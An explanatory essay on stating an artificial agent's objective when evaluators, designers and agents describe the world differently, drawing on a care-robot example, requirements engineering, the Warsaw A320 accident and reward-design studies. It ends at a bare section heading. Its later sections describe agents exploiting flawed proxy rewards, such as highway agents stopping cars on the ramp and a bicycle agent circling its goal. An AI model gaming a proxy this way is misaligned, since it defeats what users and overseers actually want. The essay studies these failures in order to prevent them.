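# Stating an artificial agent's objective when evaluators and agents describe the world in different terms

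## Evaluators, designers and agents, and the terms each of them uses

An artificial agent is a program or machine that acts to achieve a goal. The people who want the agent usually state its goal in everyday words, such as keeping a flat comfortable, solving a customer's problem or making a car journey safe. A computer cannot read any of these directly from a sensor or a file, so an engineer writes the objective in terms of quantities it can handle. If the agent learns, it may come to predict its surroundings with variables that match neither the everyday words nor the engineer's quantities. A person or a test then evaluates the agent, often in the original everyday terms. Roboticists, cognitive scientists and AI safety researchers have all encountered problems caused by these mismatches.

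### A care robot and the people around it

A daughter might buy a care robot for her elderly mother's flat and ask only that it keep her mother comfortable. The robot can adjust the heating, move the blinds, fetch a blanket and phone for help. It has a thermometer, a motion detector and a microphone.

The daughter is the user, the person who wants something done. The resident has none of the roles defined here unless someone gives her one. The evaluator is the person or mechanism that judges whether the agent did well. It may be the daughter on her Sunday visit, a nurse who reads the robot's log, or a program that scores the log. The designer is the engineer who turns "comfortable" into something a machine can compute. The controller is the part of the robot that maps sensor readings to actions. The agent is the whole system that acts, including its body, sensors, controller and any model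 of the flat it carries. Controller and agent need separate terms because a robot can carry a sensor whose readings never reach its controller, and an experiment described below depends on such a sensor.

### Ontologies, observables and proxies

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations in a person's or machine's model of the world. The daughter's ontology includes moods, bad nights and her mother's hip, while the designer's includes degrees, decibels and minutes since the last movement.

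Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, complains that knowledge engineers usually define "ontology" as Tom Gruber did in 1992, as "a specification of a conceptualization", which explains the term by a murkier one. Neuhaus takes an ontology to be a document that contains a vocabulary, notes explaining the vocabulary, and a logical theory. That is narrower than the sense needed here, since a trained neural network comes with no such document, but one of his examples still applies. "Dog is disjoint from German Shepherd" and "P is disjoint from R" have the same logical form, and a reader can tell that the first is about dogs, and that it is false, only from the English words. Similarly, a designer who names a variable "comfort score" tells other engineers what the variable is for without changing anything in the machine. Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist at the University of Zurich, makes the same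 complaint that symbols which refer only to other symbols have meaning for a designer or a user but none for the system.

An observable is a variable whose value a given party can read directly. A latent variable is one that the party's model contains but that the party has to infer. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives a compact formal version. The agent's model has a finite set of hidden states. The present state and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of the possible sensor readings. His toy case is a corridor of four squares, in which the agent can detect only whether it stands at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Write A(y | i) for the probability of reading y in state i. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two states after a reading are

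P(i | y) / P(j | y) = [A(y | i) / A(y | j)] × [P(i) / P(j)].

For the two middle squares, the bracketed term containing the A's equals 1 when the reading is "neither", so that reading doesn't change the odds between them. An agent can still use its history to tell them apart. For example, if it was at the left end and has just stepped right, it can work out which square it is in. A variable can be latent for one party and not for another. The resident feels directly whether her hip hurts, while the daughter and the robot have to infer it.

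A reward function assigns a number to states or actions, and designers train a learning agent to maximise that number. For the care robot, a designer might award one point for each minute in which the thermometer shows between 20 and 24 degrees, the microphone picks up no cry, and the motion detector has detected motion within the last three hours. Such a reward function is a proxy, a computable quantity that stands in for what the evaluator cares about. De Blanc considers reward signals in general to be proxies, because the people who build agents care about changes in the outside world. He would rather define the goal over the states of the agent's model. But he notes that a programmer who assigns values to states by hand has to understand those states, and may be unable to understand an ontology that the agent has learned from experience.

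### Three gaps in the example

Suppose the resident lies awake one afternoon with an aching hip. The room is at 22 degrees, she makes no sound, and she changed position an hour ago. The designer's rule awards full points, as it would if she were napping comfortably. Several things may be wrong here, and they need different fixes.

There may be a *sensing gap*, meaning that the controller cannot sense what matters. Its temperature, motion and sound readings are the same for the nap and the pain, so no rule based on those readings can tell them apart. Fixing this requires another instrument, perhaps a button by the bed.

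A *model gap* occurs when the agent's model has no variable for what the evaluator is describing. Suppose the robot has a better microphone, and the resident sighs in a way that any nurse would recognise as pain. The information now reaches the controller, but if the model sorts sounds only by loudness, none of its variables corresponds to pain, so an objective written over those variables cannot refer to it. Adding more microphones will not help, and the designer has to change what the model represents.

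There may also be a *verdict gap*, where the evaluator cannot see whether the relevant event happened. The daughter visits on Sunday and her mother, who dislikes complaining, says the week was fine. The daughter gives the same verdict whether the robot registered her mother's pain and fetched a hot-water bottle or did nothing.

Each of these can occur without the others. If the robot's model has a variable for pain but no sensor reading ever changes its estimate, the problem is only in the sensing. A nurse sitting by the bed closes the verdict gap while she is there, without changing the robot's sensors or model.

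None of these gaps is a disagreement about values. Suppose the resident likes her window open in January and would rather be cold than shut in, while her daughter thinks she is comfortable only when she is warm. They could know all the facts about the afternoon, in terms they both accept, and still want different things from the robot. A rough test is to imagine that all the parties have the same information and concepts, and see what they still dispute. In practice, it is hard to tell from outside whether a gap or a difference in values is the cause, since a daughter who cannot see the pain may look just like one who does not mind it.

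### Clancey's frame of reference problem

In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, William Clancey (1989) objected to explaining a robot's behaviour by knowledge stored inside it, arguing that a description of patterns in that behaviour belongs to the observer who gives it. Most cognitive scientists since the mid-1970s had explained intelligent behaviour by such stored knowledge. On their account, a robot gets round a table because its memory holds a map with the table on it. Clancey distinguished the designer's preconceptions about what the world contains, the dynamics of the robot's interaction with its environment, and the observer's theories about the resulting behaviour. He proposed asking of any program whether its representations belong to the robot, the designer or the observer.

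A viewer of a drawing by AARON, the artist Harold Cohen's drawing program, sees people standing in a garden, with depth. AARON generates each line by comparing the current state of the drawing with a desired end state, under simple two-dimensional constraints such as "find enough space". It stores no photograph-like image of the picture it is producing. According to Clancey, the observer attributes the three-dimensional properties to the result. A viewer who thought AARON had planned the scene in depth would be attributing their own ontology to the program.

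A more formal specification still depends on the designer's interpretation. Stanley Rosenschein, another researcher of the period, did without stored knowledge structures. He specified mathematically how a machine's states should relate to the states of its environment, and compiled the specification into circuits. Clancey grants that this makes the designer's assumptions explicit, but denies that it makes them objective. The specification still consists of the designer's terms, which the designer may later interpret differently. The care robot's reward rule has the same weakness. Writing "between 20 and 24 degrees" makes the rule exact but doesn't connect it more closely to comfort, because that connection exists only in the designer's interpretation.

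Another reason to doubt that an instrument could measure comfort is that comfort seems to result from a pattern of interaction between a person and their environment over time. Clancey (1989), in the companion article *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted*, gives tennis elbow as an example of a condition that arises this way. Processes wholly inside the person or wholly inside the environment can't explain it. Comfort similarly seems to depend on the room and the hip, and also on what the resident is used to and what the robot did yesterday. Pfeifer, who cites a 1991 chapter by Clancey on the problem, illustrates it with Herbert Simon's ant. The ant's path across a beach winds because the beach is uneven, so an observer who looks for the whole explanation inside the ant makes a category error.

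Clancey goes further and denies that people store representations at all, or that stored programs describing the world in advance could generate humanlike intelligence. A reader can reject both claims and still accept the warning. If the care robot lowers the blinds whenever the resident dozes off, the daughter may well call it considerate, and that is a fine description of the behaviour. But the controller may contain only a link between low motion and the blinds, and we can't tell whether it contains more from how well the word fits the behaviour.

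### External and internal fitness

Evolutionary roboticists faced the same difference when choosing what to measure. In their method, the experimenter encodes robot controllers as strings of bits, tests each on a robot, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. The rule that scores the controllers, called the fitness function, serves the same purpose as a learning agent's reward function. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, observe that no method derives a fitness function from a description of the wanted behaviour, so most people find one by trial and error. To make this more systematic, they propose a "fitness space" with three axes, which also appears in Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's book *Evolutionary Robotics*. One axis is whether the function scores the mechanism or its effects, and another is how many constraints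 the experimenter writes into the function.

The remaining axis runs from external to internal, depending on whether the robot can directly measure the components of the fitness function. Its energy level and the state of its sensors are internal components. Its exact distance from an obstacle is external, because measuring it requires a positioning system or an outside observer.

Their own main experiment uses an internal function. A small wheeled robot starts at a random spot in a rectangular arena with a lamp at one end. The lamp is off, and it comes on only when the robot passes over a black patch at the opposite end. A grey patch lies beneath the lamp. Each trial lasts 500 cycles of a tenth of a second, and the fitness is

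f = (cycles spent on the grey patch while the lamp is on) / 500.

A robot that takes 200 cycles to find the black patch and cross back, and then stays put, scores 300/500, or 0.6, about the same as the best evolved controllers. A robot that sits on the grey patch from the start scores zero, because the lamp never comes on. The function does not reward avoiding walls or driving straight.

Floreano and Urzelai classify this function as internal because sensors on the robot supply everything it needs. However, the sensor that detects the floor colour sends its output only to a host computer, which switches the lamp and counts the points, so the controller cannot sense the colour that decides its score. The controller still succeeds because it can detect light and the grey patch lies under the lamp. A sensing gap therefore need not cause failure if the controller can sense something that reliably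 accompanies what it cannot sense. If an experimenter moved the lamp but not the grey patch, the same controller would presumably drive to the light and score little or nothing. The experiment did not test this, but Floreano and Urzelai warn that evolved controllers exploit regularities of their environment and may fail when these change.

They also ran the task on a larger robot, where a computer worked out the score from the location given by a laser positioning system. By their own criterion, that measurement relies on external equipment, although the task is nearly the same. So the axis classifies how the score is measured, and the same wish can fall at either end of it.

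The distance between a predator robot and its prey is an external function. In simulations by Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, the prey scored more the further away it stayed, and the predator scored more the closer it got. In *Evolutionary Robots*, Floreano and Urzelai (2000) report an experiment that instead used an internal function, the time until contact, which the robots' onboard clocks can measure. A predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey. The experimenters then took the best robots evolved under the time measure and rescored them by distance. Most of the best prey did equally well on both measures. The predators did very badly on distance, although they were good at catching prey. Some waited by a wall like a spider, and others attacked only when the prey was moving in a particular direction, so they spent most of each trial far from it.

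The prey could move faster than the predator, which makes constant pursuit a poor way to hunt. Suppose one predator trails just behind the prey for the whole trial and never touches it, while another waits in a corner and catches it a third of the way through. The distance function ranks the pursuer first, and the time function ranks the one in the corner first. The distance function reflects an observer's idea of what hunting looks like. Floreano and Urzelai conclude that engineers are more likely to impose such ideas on machines when they use external functions, and more likely to reconsider them when they use internal ones.

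The experiment only partly supports Floreano and Urzelai. Time to contact is easier for the robots to measure, but it is also closer to what anyone wants from a predator, and that may explain more of the better result. One of their own hypothetical examples suggests the opposite. For a walking robot they consider f = c + d, where c is motor activity and d is the state of a bump sensor under the belly. Both components are internal, and a robot maximises the sum by driving its legs hard while keeping its belly off the floor. They acknowledge that such a robot may dance without getting anywhere. Adding the distance walked to f would discourage the dancing, but measuring that distance would require equipment outside the robot.

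The designer of the care robot has the same choice. The number of minutes within a temperature band is an internal measure, which the robot can compute in any flat with nobody else present. A nurse's hourly rating of the resident's comfort is an external measure. It is much closer to what the daughter meant, and the designer can collect it on a trial ward, but it is unavailable once the robot moves into a flat without a nurse. Floreano and Urzelai advise against external functions for much the same reason when an experimenter plans to start evolution in simulation and continue it on a physical robot.

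However, their axis does not account for the verdict gap. Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* describes external variables as those available only to an outside observer "with access to precise information". An arena with a laser positioning system has such an observer, but the daughter on her Sunday visit has no precise information about the week, and even the nurse on the trial ward infers the resident's comfort from her face and what she chooses to say.

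## From a requirement about the world to a rule over sensor readings

In the 1990s, software engineers developed a way to write down what a designer must assume to get from a customer's wish to a working program. Its best-known statement is "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997. Looking back on that paper, Zave says that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". A customer who orders a lift controller wants something to happen to lifts and passengers, and cares about what the computer does internally only as a means to that result.

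### Requirement, assumptions and specification

The scheme separates the machine (the computer and its program) from the environment (the part of the world where people will look for the machine's effects). For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the buttons and the passengers. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) calls the overlap between the two shared phenomena. When the sensor at the second floor switches on, a bit in the computer's memory changes with it, and Jackson treats this as one state that belongs to both sides. The position of the lift car and the departure of a passenger who has given up waiting are not shared.

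The designer then needs three descriptions:

- R, the requirement, describes what the customer wants to be true of the environment, for example that the lift comes to the floor where someone pressed the button. It need not mention the machine.
- W, the domain assumptions, describes what is true of the environment however the machine behaves. (Jackson writes E for this.)
- S, the specification, describes how the machine should behave, and mentions only shared phenomena.

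The design is sound if

W, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S, with no further facts about the environment needed. The argument that R follows is called a satisfaction argument. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde discusses its use in deriving specifications from requirements.

A programmer should be able to implement S without knowing anything about lifts, which restricts what S may contain. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), Jackson and Zave require the machine to share every phenomenon that S mentions and to control every phenomenon that S constrains. Jackson adds in the 1997 article that any condition in S must depend only on the history of shared phenomena. S may therefore include "Switch the motor off when the sensor at the requested floor comes on" but not "Switch the motor off eight inches below the floor", because the machine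 has no direct access to the car's position.

Jackson's lift example shows how W connects the two. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. If the motor switches off while the car is rising, the car coasts another 8 inches. So the machine starts the motor upwards and switches it off when the sensor turns on. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, and it coasts to a stop 0.25 inches below it.

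Now suppose that the brake wears and the car coasts 10 inches. It stops 1.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip on the step. The program still does exactly what S prescribes. S doesn't mention the brake, so testing the program against S would not reveal the fault. S alone can guarantee R only if R concerns nothing except shared phenomena. Customers usually care about things further from the machine, and then the guarantee also depends on W being true.

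Sometimes no S can satisfy the requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to state formally, but ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button or which one left, so no program can do it. Jackson counts closing this sensing gap as work on the environment, not as software development.

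### Tying formal terms to the world

A satisfaction argument can be logically valid and still fail if its terms do not refer to what the reader thinks. Jackson therefore asks the designer to give each basic term a designation, an informal rule for recognising the thing it names. The rule for "Mother(x, y)" might be "x is the genetic mother of y", which is better than "x is the mother of y" because the reader doesn't have to guess whether stepmothers count. Even good rules have hard cases, and Jackson advises choosing basic terms for which such cases are rare. He rejects "flight" as a basic term for an airline system because nobody can say in general whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly one flight.

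Designers can introduce other terms by definition, but a definition adds no information about the world. In Jackson's warehouse example, the *expected* stock of widgets is defined as total recorded deliveries minus total recorded issues. The *actual* stock is the number of widgets on the shelves, which someone can count. The statement that the two are equal is a claim about the warehouse, and theft could make it false.

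The care robot's comfort score is also a matter of definition, and the machine can calculate it without error. The claim that the score tracks the resident's comfort is separate and belongs in W.

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant faced a mistake of this kind in 1979. A light on the control panel was supposed to show that a valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. The valve was actually open. Jackson lists this as a contributing cause of the accident and blames the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut".

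### The four-variable model

Jackson's W combines facts about the lift with facts about its sensors. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, keep these apart, which makes it easier to see where measurement error enters. They use four sets of variables, each a function of time:

- *Monitored* variables, m, are the quantities in the world that the user wants the system to measure, such as the true temperature of a room.
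- *Input* variables, i, are the values in the computer's input registers, such as the temperature reading.
- *Output* variables, o, are the values in its output registers, such as a command to the heater.
- *Controlled* variables, c, are the quantities in the world that the system is meant to control, such as the heat the heater gives off.

Five relations connect them. IN(m, i) holds when the sensors could produce the readings i if the true values were m. SOF(i, o) holds when the software could respond to i with o, and OUT(o, c) holds when the output devices could turn o into c. NAT(m, c), short for nature, holds when physics and the existing equipment allow m and c to occur together. Finally, REQ(m, c) holds when the customer would accept c given m. The software is acceptable if, for every m, i, o and c,

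IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c).

In other words, whatever the true temperature, anything that the devices, the software and nature allow the heater to do must be acceptable to the customer at that temperature. Roughly, REQ corresponds to R, SOF corresponds to S, and IN, OUT and NAT together make up W.

Parnas and Madey account for sensor error by making IN a relation, which allows several readings for one true value. Suppose a thermometer can be wrong by half a degree either way, and the customer wants the heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees. Software that switches the heater on only at readings below 20 is unacceptable, because a room at 19.6 degrees can give a reading of 20.1. If the designer raises the threshold to 20.5, the heater will always be on below 20 degrees, but it may also be on in a room at 20.9 degrees, where the thermometer can show 20.4.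 The customer has to tolerate that or pay for a better thermometer. REQ is also a relation, so that it can record how much error in the controlled quantities the customer will tolerate.

If the thermometer breaks, the true temperature and the reading no longer satisfy IN, so the formula's left-hand side is false and any behaviour by the software counts as acceptable. Parnas and Madey point this out and suggest writing additional versions of the relations for broken devices, with weaker demands on the result. This helps with the failures a designer has thought of.

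Parnas and Madey allow even "the wishes of a human user" among the environmental quantities, so a designer could make comfort a monitored variable. They acknowledge that a system often cannot measure what interests the user and has to measure something related instead, but they still recommend writing the requirement in the user's terms. The advice is sound, but it moves the difficulty into IN. The resident's nap and her silent pain produce the same readings, so if REQ requires different responses to them, no choice of SOF can satisfy the formula.

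### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 arriving from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The accident is now a standard example of a false domain assumption.

Jackson used a simplified version in "The World and the Machine" (1995). The requirement is that the pilot can use reverse thrust, which redirects the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The machine cannot sense this, but it receives pulses from the wheels. The designer assumes that the pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. On a wet runway, however, the wheels can aquaplane, sliding over the water without turning. The second assumption is then false, and the machine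 withholds reverse thrust from a pilot who badly needs it.

The official report, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), describes a different rule and a different failure. Reverse thrust required the aircraft's weight to compress the shock absorbers on both main landing legs, and did not depend on wheel signals. The ground spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, needed either the same compression, with a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both legs.

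Other crews had reported windshear, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal, and they also had a strong tailwind. They banked to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left landing gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers started to work only after that.

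The commission attributes those nine seconds to the light, fast, banked touchdown. The two legs together had to carry 12,600 kg, only about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, but at that speed the wings still supported too much of it. The failed assumption was roughly that an aircraft on the runway rests firmly on both legs.

Water mattered mainly because it reduced the braking once the systems were working. The commission thinks aquaplaning probably began at the start of the rollout. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the spoilers and reversers were released. If water kept the wheels from spinning up during those seconds, something like Jackson's story may be true of the brakes. But the commission does not make that connection, and it gives two inconsistent accounts of the wheel speed the brakes required.

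The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The commission estimated that it needed roughly another 310 metres to stop and that it had covered 755 metres during the nine-second delay, so braking earlier might have kept it on the runway.

The example still holds after the correction. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, reports that the braking software operated according to its specification. S held, W was false, and so R failed. The extract also explains that the designers were cautious because reverse thrust in the air is catastrophic. A rule that accepted one compressed leg would have released the reversers earlier at Warsaw, but it might also release them on an aircraft that touches down on one wheel and bounces back into the air.

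The accident also raises a question about R that the simplified version omits, namely whether the aircraft was "on the runway" during those nine seconds. The pilots thought it was, because the jolt on the right side gave them the false impression that both legs were down. The commission calls that first contact "casual" and counts only the later moment as full touchdown. The designation of an apparently simple term can therefore be hard to settle even in one of the most carefully engineered domains.

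The commission names the crew's decisions as the cause of the Warsaw accident, so it was not purely a specification failure. The crew continued to land with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although they could still have broken off the landing. The commission says the design also affected their actions by limiting their use of the braking systems. The crew could not override the lock-out, and the commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override.

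### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues named a research programme that applies the same structure to artificial agents. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

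The vocabulary differs from Zave and Jackson's in a way that can mislead. The world model corresponds to W. The safety specification corresponds to R, not S, because it refers to states of the modelled world. The AI system's behaviour corresponds to S. An engineer who proves that a system meets its "specification" in this sense has proved more than an engineer who checked the A320's braking software against its rule, but the proof still depends on W.

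One objection is that the world model must already contain the user's concepts. If the model has no variable for pain, a specification written over it cannot rule out the care robot leaving the resident in pain, and a verifier may certify a robot that does so. The variables in a model learned from data may not correspond to any human terms. De Blanc raised this concern about goals defined over an agent's learned states.

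Proponents reply that safety requires much less than a full account of what people want. A specification might limit the concentration of a toxin or the voltage on a power line, and scientists already have tested models that contain those quantities. They add that people need not accept whatever model a machine learns. Under Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, human experts were to build and check formal world models with the help of AI systems, so that the experts could include the concepts they needed.

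Later work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), addresses doubt about whether the model is right by considering many candidate theories of the world at once. They derive bounds on the probability of harm by looking for theories that are plausible given the data and predict a high risk of harm from the proposed action. This protects against choosing the wrong theory if the true theory is among the candidates. But the method takes the definition of harm as given, so it does not answer the objection about concepts.

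The replies are convincing for toxins and power lines, where people can measure the quantity in the specification. They are much weaker for a robot that is supposed to keep someone comfortable. Even if experts added a comfort variable to the model and agreed on every equation containing it, the proof would still depend on the claim that calculated comfort matches actual comfort. The warehouse example depends on a similar claim, but there someone can check it by counting the widgets.

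## From a user's wish to a reward function

A specification S, in Jackson's sense, prescribes what a program should do in response to its inputs. For a task such as driving, nobody can list the right response to every scene, so designers may use reinforcement learning, which requires them to turn R into a score instead of writing S. The agent tries actions, receives a number from the reward function after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The total over one drive is the return, and the rule the agent uses to choose actions is its policy.

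Textbooks give little guidance on how to design a reward when no measure of performance already exists. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found only four paragraphs on the subject in the standard text.

### Attributes, measurements and weights

The designer of a self-driving car's reward function begins by listing whatever makes one drive better than another. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and people who live beside the road would not all weigh these the same way.

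Each attribute then needs a measurement. A simple way to measure progress is to reward the fraction of the route that the car covers in each time step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. But a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would then average 0.5, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second service. The value of a partial trip also depends on why the passenger is travelling. Someone going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack, and the car usually can't tell which.

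The other attributes are harder to measure. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, and these have no common unit. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes late, even if the car was never in danger. The designer could record whether the passenger books again or ask for a rating after each ride, but such ratings are biased. Knox and colleagues admit that "passenger experience" is too poorly defined for them to know what to measure. The care robot's designer has the same problem with comfort.

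Finally, the designer combines the measurements into one number, usually by weighting each one and adding the results. This assumes that more of one attribute can always make up for less of another. Suppose a drive is good if the car arrives without a collision and bad otherwise. No choice of weights on "arrived" and "collided" gives 1 to that outcome and 0 to the other three combinations.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that the designer does not have to invent weights. American government agencies already put a price on small risks of death. In 2020, the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which prices a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. Using money forces the designer to state the trade-off openly, but someone still has to price outcomes such as a passenger's fright. Designers can also learn weights from people's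 choices, infer them from a reward written for other conditions (inverse reward design), or have a language model write the reward. Learning only the weights does not change the choice of attributes.

### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten had fully described its reward function and the related settings. They developed eight checks:

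| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward covers how to drive as well as what the drive achieves |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | The returns favour a gamble that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | Trained agents repeatedly misbehave in a way that earns reward |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward |
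| Redundant attributes | Two attributes count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tunes the reward until a particular agent drives well |
| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the reward or the task |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. All eight research teams that described their design process had worked by trial and error. This fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, so it may encourage different behavior when either changes. Knox and colleagues still accept changes to the reward when the designer learns something new about the goal from watching an agent.

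Shaping means adding rewards that guide the agent towards good behaviour. It is tempting because the outcomes that matter may come only at the end of a long drive. Knox and colleagues counted 13 of the 19 papers that did this, and two more that arguably did. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, keeping to one lane or overtaking. These are often good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied in detail, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. Classifying a reward as shaping takes some judgment. One doubtful case rewarded keeping to the right, which is required by law in some American states and is only a habit in others.

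A safe way to shape has existed since 1999, when Andrew Ng and colleagues published it. The designer chooses a function Φ that says how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains Φ when it enters a state and loses it again on leaving, so over an endless run everything cancels except a term for the starting state. The extra reward therefore cannot change which policy is best. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had reported in 1998 what can happen without this cancellation. They rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely. Under Ng's rule, riding away would have cost it what it had earned by riding closer.

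### How many crashes a reward function accepts

To check whether ten reward functions for driving ranked outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the functions, and in seven of those the car that crashed had the higher return.

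One of the seven, by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, was for driving through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car earns up to 5 points for its speed and loses 0.1 for the time taken. It also loses 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. Knox and colleagues assume a 125-metre route at 5 metres per second. A car that leaves the lane and crashes halfway has driven for 125 time steps, so its return is 625 − 12.5 − 10 − 1 = 601.5. A car that stays parked until the 50-second time limit gets −50.

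For the two reward functions that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

The simpler of the two, by Isele and colleagues, was for turning at an intersection. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. With a 20-second limit, the returns are −1 for the parked car, 0.8 for a success and −10.1 for a crash halfway. Solving the equation gives p = 0.835, or about five successes per crash. The route is only about 20 metres long, so driving has a higher expected return than parking as long as the car covers more than 0.11 km per collision.

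The stricter of the two reward functions set the limit at 1.02 km per collision. According to Knox and colleagues, that still allows crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Their estimate is therefore about 2,000 km per collision. For Isele's reward function to set the same limit, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

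A longer time limit also makes crashing more acceptable, although designers often set the limit only to keep training manageable. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when the car's view was blocked. With that limit and everything else unchanged, the parked car's return falls to −3, and the break-even distance drops from 0.11 km to about 0.05 km.

These calculations use assumed speeds and distances, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But even the best result is off by a factor of 2,000, so better assumptions would hardly change the conclusion. One practical argument for small penalties is that an agent facing a huge penalty early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or treat the small penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true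 value as the driving improves.

In these failures, the designers chose weights without working out what those weights implied. They knew that crashes were bad, and the simulator registers every crash, so none of the three gaps in the care robot example is needed to explain the failures.

### Pan and colleagues' nine proxies

Knox and colleagues judged reward functions by calculation, whereas Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on deliberately flawed ones. Their four simulated tasks were controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a "true" reward and one or more proxies, then trained agents on a proxy and scored them by the true reward.

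The nine proxies fall into three classes by type of error. A *misweighting* proxy gives the right attributes the wrong weights. An *ontological* proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of average journey time. A *scope* proxy measures the right thing in only part of the relevant area, such as on the highway but not on the side streets.

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, meaning the true reward fell as the researchers trained larger networks. These were three of the four ontological errors, the only scope error and one of the four misweightings. In four of these cases the fall was abrupt and came with a visible change in behaviour.

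A clear example is a simulated highway with an on-ramp, where the agent controls some of the cars and human-like simulated drivers control the rest. The true reward depends on average commuting time, but the proxy reward uses average speed instead. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the passengers in those cars stuck.

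Mean speed and mean travel time can rise together. Suppose ten cars have 3 km to travel. If all of them merge and drive at 25 metres per second, each takes 120 seconds. If one stops on the ramp, the other nine can drive at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds each. The mean speed rises from 25 to (9 × 30 + 0) / 10 = 27 metres per second. If the stopped car counts as taking one hour, the mean time rises from 120 to (9 × 100 + 3,600) / 10 = 450 seconds. A stopped car can lower the mean speed only by a limited amount, because its speed cannot fall below zero, but it can add any amount to the mean time. In this example, the mean time rises if the stopped car takes more than five minutes.

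Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs. It was positive in most cases, even for fully trained agents that scored poorly on the true reward, and negative only in the highway case. A designer who checked this correlation might well have missed the danger.

These counts do not show that ontological errors are the worst kind. One of the three harmful ontological errors, in the COVID task, left political cost out of the reward. Another, in the insulin task, used medical risk where the true reward was the patient's expected spending on insulin and hospital visits. A doctor might defend the supposed proxy, so this looks more like a disagreement about values. The highway task is the only harmful case in which the proxy and the true reward were plainly two measures of one concept. Even there, the simulator contained both speed and journey time, so neither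 party lacked a concept that the other had. Whether a proxy counts as harmful also depends on what the researchers varied. They list the misweighted Riverraid proxy as harmless, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

The experiments are old and used small networks. They showed that a more capable agent can score lower on the true reward, but they provide little evidence about how often current systems fail this way.

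### Proxies that omit an attribute

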